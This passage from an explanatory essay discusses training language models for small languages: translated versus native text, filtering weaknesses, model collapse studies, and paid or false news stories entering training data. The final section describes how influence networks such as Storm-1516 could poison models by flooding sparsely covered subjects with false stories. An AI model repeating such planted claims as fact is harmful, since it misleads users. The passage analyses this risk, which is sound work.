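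Norwegian tests written by Norwegians gave a different result. Models trained on native text were better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster, and they led throughout training. In a blind comparison of fluency with 482 human judgments, native-text models won more often in five of six languages, though some languages had very few judgments. An AI judge did not find this advantage.

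Kunz isolated the effect of translation more directly by training small models on English text machine-translated from 24 languages. None predicted native English as well as a model trained on native English. On news text, with a gigabyte of training data, the native model's perplexity was 11.75 and the best translated-text model's was 13.28. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The translations also had fewer distinct words than native text of the same size, 27% fewer when translated from Javanese and 58% fewer from Kinyarwanda. Translating into English is easier than translating out of it, so the losses in the other direction are probably larger.

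Unlike the heights in the earlier example, translated text can help because it brings in information from a much larger pool of human writing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this point. In its networks of models, a model that trains only on another model's output doesn't collapse if that other model learns only from stable sources. But an English source can't supply Maltese idioms or news from Valletta.

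Idahl and colleagues recommend translated text as a supplement to native text, but they haven't tested it in the smallest languages, where it adds the most. They also warn that future web crawls will pick up their own collection. They label it as synthetic, but the label can get lost when someone copies the text.

### Why filters work less well in small languages

Developers filter web pages before training models on them. Software identifies each page's language, removes duplicates, and applies rules to discard pages with banned words or traces of translation plug-ins. A classifier then scores the remaining pages for quality. Each step tends to work worse in a small language.

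Language identification makes more mistakes in small languages, so more pages are labeled with the wrong language. Filtering by word list can be crude even in English. One well-known collection dropped every page that contained any of about 400 words, including pages on which minority groups had reclaimed a slur. Idahl and colleagues note that the quality filter behind their English source favors factual, formal prose over dialect and everyday speech. A similar filter could discard much of the authentic writing in a language that people mostly speak or mix with English words.

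Thompson and colleagues found that a program widely used to match sentences with their translations scored machine translations nearly three points higher than human ones. Keeping only the best-scoring pairs would therefore favor machine translations.

Strict filtering is also a bigger problem in languages with less text. Discarding 90% of the words leaves 1.85 trillion in English but only 57 million in Swahili, so a developer working in Swahili has to loosen the filter or train on very little text.

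Thompson and colleagues suggest discarding sentences that have translations in many other languages, which can be done without knowing the language. This would remove the boat-owner articles, but also good translations of scripture or health advice.

Filters can help if they test whether a text is useful. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two language models with about seven billion parameters on generated text for ten rounds. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the best 70% of passages prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not. To pick the best passages, a larger model checked whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary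 preserved its meaning. The test was only in English, and a small language may have no larger model that works well enough in that language to do the filtering.

### Paid and false stories

The invented story about Coca-Cola and the Super Bowl would probably pass all three of those checks, since it was clear, consistent and easy to summarize. Nobody seems to have measured how many paid or false stories get through developers' filters, but most probably do, because quality classifiers score the writing and can't determine whether an event happened or who paid for the article. A filter could detect the repetition in a bland slideshow with 56 nearly identical slides, but jeansa is usually a competent news item published among honest ones on an established site.

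Removing duplicates doesn't help much, because software that looks for copied passages misses paraphrases. Developers could exclude the sites on lists like NewsGuard's, but those lists cover few small languages and leave out most newspapers that sell an occasional story.

The random errors in the accumulation proof partly cancel, but the errors in paid stories are all in the same direction, the one the sponsor wants. Suppose that in the height example someone adds 1 cm to every generated height. Even with all the old data in the pool, the estimate is about 1.9 cm too high after ten generations and 4.2 cm after 100, and it keeps rising. If half of every new batch consisted of honest measurements, the error would level off at 1 cm. New reporting limits the error in a training set in the same way, and a newsroom that closes stops supplying it.

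A false story's influence on a model depends less on the size of the language than on how much else has been written about its subject. Thousands of English pages describe an American president, so ten false ones may change little. A provincial governor may appear in only a dozen articles in the local language, and if a sponsor paid for eight of them, a model has little else to learn from. Such subjects would be the easiest targets for networks like Storm-1516, whose false stories chatbots have already repeated.
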